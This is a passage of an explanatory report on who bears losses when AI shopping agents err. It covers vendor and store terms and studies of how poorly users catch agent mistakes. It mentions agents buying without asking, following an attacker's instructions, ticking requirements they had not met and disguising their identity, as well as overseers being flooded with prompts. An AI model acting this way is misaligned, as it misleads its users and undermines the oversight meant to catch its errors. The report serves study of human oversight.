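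A record can't show that the limits matched what the user meant. If the agent turned "a shirt for work" into "any shirt under $30" and the user approved that wording, a party could prove that the user approved it but not that the user read it carefully. A purchase outside the protocol, such as one with a card saved on a shop's website, might leave no such record.

A spending limit also leaves many decisions to the agent. In an example from PYMNTS, a traveller tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent may choose a non-refundable fare and add travel insurance while staying within the budget. The proposed Legal Context Protocol would record the terms the merchant offered and those the agent accepted, and would hold expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approved them. This would at least separate the traveller's choices from the agent's, but the parties would still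 have to agree on who pays for a bad choice.

Better records won't always help the user. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that action logs could help companies show that a user had authorised the agent. A complete log would help someone who told the agent not to buy, but it would count against someone who approved the wrong shoes out of habit.

US senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would require some agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require companies to connect their records from the original request to the final outcome, the connection missing in the shirt example.

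### Shops' own terms

Users also have agreements with the websites where their agents shop. Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS. The Machine Herald (2026), in an article written by an AI model, quotes Target's wording as "authorized by you". If a customer's agent orders the wrong lamp, Target can therefore say the customer agreed in advance to accept the agent's purchases.

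Target's terms don't necessarily decide a dispute between the customer and the bank, because the bank has to apply the federal rules on unauthorised use and a shop's contract can't change them. But Target could offer the clause as evidence that the customer had given the agent authority. The Machine Herald reported in May that courts had not yet tested how the rules apply when a consumer voluntarily gives an AI that authority.

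Amazon objects to some agents using its shop at all. In a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Comet was not authorised to access its store or customers' accounts, and accused Perplexity of disguising the agent. Amazon argued that agents have to identify themselves so that a service can monitor them and restrict conduct that harms customers. A service partly relies on agents to do this because, as the technical weblog Educated Guesswork explains, an agentic browser loads and displays pages with the same kind of engine as an ordinary browser.

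Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for a real person, and asked the court to stop Comet from making purchases. The case is about whether an agent may use a store's site. A ruling for either company wouldn't by itself determine who pays when a permitted agent orders the wrong item.

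Amazon's action against Muse in September 2026 involved users more directly. Business Standard reported that people who tried to shop through Muse saw a message saying that continued access by an "unauthorised AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon also complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would access the store. For a customer who sees this message, stopping the agent is safer, because trying again could put their own Amazon account at risk.

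Under Anthropic's terms, users promise that they have the permissions needed for Claude to take actions and to work with third-party services. If a website's terms prohibit agents, the user may be unable to keep that promise, and could breach both the website's terms and Anthropic's with one task. Few people will read a shop's terms before asking an agent to compare prices there, and the agent may choose the website itself.

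### Why vendors write these clauses, and the reply

Anthropic justifies its terms by saying that AI is still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety, and that the company wouldn't offer its services on these terms without the limits on liability. The second reason is partly about cost, since a company that charges $20 a month can't easily insure each subscriber against the loss of a $3,000 holiday. To do so, it would probably have to raise prices or prevent agents from handling expensive tasks.

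OpenAI's agent clauses suggest another reason to hold users responsible, since users choose the agent's access, authority and instructions. Only the user knows whether size 43 was correct or whether a meeting could move to Thursday. Users can also withhold a payment card or keep the agent out of their email. If the vendor paid for every loss, some users might give agents broad access and vague instructions.

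The case for holding users responsible is strongest for mistakes they could have prevented. It is much weaker when an agent buys something without asking or follows an attacker's instructions, because the vendor trains the model and decides how to detect attacks. A user can't fix a model that confuses an order button with a link. Making the vendor pay for at least some of these losses would give it a stronger reason to prevent them.

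Users can challenge the clauses under the US contract law doctrine of unconscionability, which allows a court to refuse to enforce an extremely unfair term, particularly if the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms placing all responsibility on the user may be hard to enforce for this reason. But courts don't strike out a term merely because it favours the company, and a limit on liability may look more reasonable for a free product than for an expensive subscription that includes payments.

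The law of agency could give users another argument. A human agent, such as an estate agent, usually owes the client duties of loyalty and care. OpenAI and xAI expressly deny in their business terms that they are the customer's agent, but Loyal Agents found no such denial in the consumer terms it examined. This leaves some room to argue that a company whose product acts for consumers owes them similar duties. The argument is difficult because none of the four companies accepted those duties either.

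Loyal Agents proposes that providers accept duties in their contracts, such as keeping information confidential, managing conflicts of interest and getting confirmation. A company that builds a shopping agent on another company's model could accept these duties even if the model's maker did not. A promise to ask before every purchase would change the egg case considerably, because a user whose agent bought without asking could claim that the provider had broken the contract.

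## How well users supervise in practice

To stop an agent's mistake from causing harm, a user has to notice it, understand what is wrong and act before it takes effect. Suppose an agent is about to pay for a hotel room in the wrong month. The user might overlook the date, see it but assume the hotel was full in the right month, or recognise the mistake only after the agent has paid.

Anthropic's usage data show how often people approve and interrupt an agent, but not how many mistakes they overlook. Researchers can measure that in experiments, where they know which actions or answers are wrong, but the experiments on computer-use agents have been small.

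### How often users approve and interrupt

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 per cent. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have become more reliable, or both. Both figures leave out actions for which users no longer see a prompt. According to the August post, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which run programs on the computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

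Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they gain experience. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40 per cent. Claude Code still asked before each action by default, so these users had chosen automatic approval.

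Experienced users stopped Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor actively, letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, also found that people tended to step back as their confidence in an agent grew. How closely they watched also depended on risk, complexity and time pressure.

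But interruptions are only a rough measure of attention. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who have turned off approvals can object only by interrupting. The data also can't include the times when a user should have interrupted but didn't.

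Coding sessions may not represent browser use. A programmer can test the agent's work and restore an earlier version of a file, so letting the agent continue is safer than when it is sending emails, which can't be taken back once read. But a shopper may find a shoe size easier to judge than a programmer finds a shell command. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 agent actions from its developer interface, which covers more kinds of work. Nearly half were still software engineering, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

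### What a high approval rate can hide

Users who approve 97 per cent of prompts may be clicking without reading, or nearly all the proposed actions may be sound. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests habit, but also thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

Suppose an agent asks users to approve 1,000 actions, 10 of which are wrong. A careful user catches 8 of the wrong actions and a hurried user catches 2. Neither refuses a correct action.

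| | Wrong actions refused | Wrong actions approved | All approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 8 | 2 | 992 | 99.2% |
| Hurried user | 2 | 8 | 998 | 99.8% |

The careful user prevents four times as many mistakes as the hurried user, but their approval rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points. If the hurried user also wrongly refused six harmless actions, the rates would be identical.

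Claude Code's users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 prompts, but this rate alone doesn't show how well they catch mistakes. If 10 of the 1,000 proposed actions were wrong, users could be catching all 10 and refusing another 20 because they preferred a different approach. If 50 were wrong, users would be missing at least 20. To measure the share of wrong actions that users refuse, someone has to plant mistakes or identify them afterwards.

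Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands in an experiment with paid testers, who refused only 13.6 per cent of them. The testers' approvals therefore can't be explained by the commands being safe.

### Noticing a mistake

Anthropic reports that the testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were in an evaluation, though not which behaviour it measured, so people working unobserved might refuse even fewer.

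This decline means that adding prompts can backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system can become less safe if it refers too many actions to a tiring reviewer. It also argues that designers should limit referrals, partly because an attacker could flood the reviewer with them. If Anthropic's figures held elsewhere, a person would be more than three times as likely to refuse a dangerous action near the start of a session as after 50 prompts.

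Psychologists studied similar failures in factories and aircraft long before browser agents existed. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her point that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where little happened.

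In a 2010 review of later experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this complacency affects both experts and beginners. The problem is worse when errors are rare, because someone who has seen the system work hundreds of times has little reason to look closely.

Browser agents usually work correctly, and people want to do something else while they run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 people using Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a computer-use agent. Eight wanted to leave the agent running while they worked on other things.

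The loss of skill probably matters less for everyday errands. Someone who lets an agent book flights for a year will still know how to compare two fares, but won't know which fares the agent passed over on a particular day. But browser users lack some protections that plant operators have, such as training, shifts and colleagues.

#### People watching Operator

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether supervisors notice websites that try to manipulate them. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. The test websites contained 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Participants watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause, continue or skip to show disagreement.

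Participants who supervised avoided more of the manipulation than people working alone. Avoidance was higher for 10 of the 16 designs, stayed at 100 per cent for four and was lower for two.

| Design | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
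| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so small differences could be due to chance. Operator also paused by itself before some sensitive steps, which may have improved the results.

Although participants avoided more manipulation when supervising Operator, they reported noticing none in 66 per cent of the supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent of the tasks they did alone. Many stopped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Participants also looked mostly at what Operator had selected, and one said of the alternatives to a product, "I did not even see other ones."

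When Operator asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action. This looks much better than the result for Anthropic's testers, but some of those testers had already answered more than 50 prompts, while Tang and colleagues' participants watched eight short tasks with few prompts. People may read an occasional prompt carefully but not a long series of them.

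### Understanding what is wrong

Users can notice something odd and still misjudge it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants run three tasks at the same time. All of them worked at a large technology company and were familiar with agents, so they probably had an advantage over ordinary users. They could edit the agent's plan, approve certain actions and take over the browser.

The simplest task was to add a pizza to a restaurant cart, and one of nine completed attempts went wrong. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. Five of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes went wrong. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

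The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was failing to find the child's ticket price and estimating it instead. This happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The other three may have accepted the total because it looked like the result of a calculation.

#### Checking a finished answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work, again with 12 people. Participants saw finished answers, some of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They knew they were looking for mistakes, so inattention explains less of what they missed.

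| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The displays were tested on different tasks, so task difficulty could explain part of the difference. The times include thinking aloud and filling in answers. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price. The list of assumptions showed choices that a summary of steps would hide, such as whether the family wanted guest tickets.

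The researchers combined the most useful features into a new display and tested it against Magentic-UI's existing one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. Their accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display, and that accuracy improved only because they rejected fewer correct answers with the new one.

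The new display also made people more confident in their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old display. The green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed, because the agent could tick requirements it hadn't met.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem with a coding agent. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they missed hidden defects because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed them or, sometimes, because they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Someone reviewing a travel booking could make the same kind of error by carefully checking the price and hotel name in the confirmation email but not comparing the dates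 with their calendar.

Reading more doesn't always help users catch a mistake, because even a long log may contain nothing about it. Tang and colleagues found that 13 of their 22 participants had to guess why Operator made its choices. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. A prompt that gave the reason for the choice and the main alternatives would let the user check that assumption, provided the agent reported both accurately.

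### Acting before the mistake takes effect

The time a user has to intervene depends on the product. A confirmation prompt holds the action until the user answers, while a user who is only watching may have a second or two before the next click. In Tang and colleagues' study, eight participants described switching between Operator's written plan and its browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Participants watched a recording they could pause, so the study may overstate how well people would intervene in a live session.

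In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the user. Those built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they didn't help users to the same extent in stopping or correcting a problematic action once it was visible.

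Approving a plan therefore seems more useful for preventing mistakes than for catching them later. A user can remove a bad step before the agent starts, but the plan can't show a misleading button on a page the agent hasn't opened. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A user who does this may pay less attention when the agent departs from the plan.

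Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended both on having the right controls and on whether participants could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgment. Even when a stop button is always visible, users still have to work out when to press it. The study found no strategy that was best on every subjective measure, so its results don't support requiring plan approval, or any other method, for every task.

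Developers already do much of their supervision before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The first two don't require quick reactions. A shopper might do the equivalent by naming the exact product and a maximum price in the request.

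Even a user who notices and understands a mistake in time may be unable to correct it through the agent. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two participants caught this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them. Other participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, but could only accept or reject its proposal.

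### The time supervision takes

An agent saves time only if instructing it, supervising it and repairing its mistakes take less time than doing the task by hand. Among early users of Operator, Simon Willison noted how often it asked for confirmation, while Geoffrey Fowler saved time by not watching it but then couldn't stop it from buying eggs. In August 2026, the MacStories reviewer still had to get through several CAPTCHA challenges during sign-in before ChatGPT could collect his data.

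Watching the agent takes more of the user's time than any other form of supervision. If the agent is no faster than the user at a task, a user who watches throughout saves typing but no time. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study called the agent's slowness a major drawback, and it was much of the reason they wanted to leave it running.

Checking the result afterwards takes less effort, but it can still take several minutes. In the researchers' final study, participants took an average of 233 seconds to judge an answer with the old display and 221 seconds with the new one. The study used difficult research questions and a soft limit of five minutes. A grocery receipt should take less time to check, but the figures give an idea of how long it takes to check tasks that require several sources.

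Suppose a user delegates 20 such tasks, each of which would take 10 minutes by hand, or 200 minutes in total, and the agent gets two wrong. Checking every answer at 233 seconds each takes about 78 minutes, so the user saves 122 minutes, minus the time spent writing requests and fixing mistakes. At the detection rate in the study, the user would find about one of the two errors. If each task took only four minutes by hand, checking would take almost as long as doing the tasks, and the user would still miss about one error.

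The same reasoning can make quick approvals look sensible. In the example of 1,000 prompts, suppose the careful user spends five seconds on each and the hurried user spends one. The careful user spends 67 more minutes and prevents six more mistakes, which is about 11 minutes per mistake. That time is well spent if the mistake is a non-refundable flight, but not if a typical mistake takes three minutes to undo, as may have been true of most of the errors OpenAI found in its first test of Operator. Users have to choose how closely to read before they know which kind of mistake a prompt contains.

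Vendors and employers also have a commercial reason to reduce prompts. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted automatic review in Claude Code, people who used it completed about 25 per cent more code changes. Automatic review may not have caused the whole difference, because more productive teams may have been more likely to adopt it. The figure also leaves out the time people later spent finding and fixing errors in those changes.
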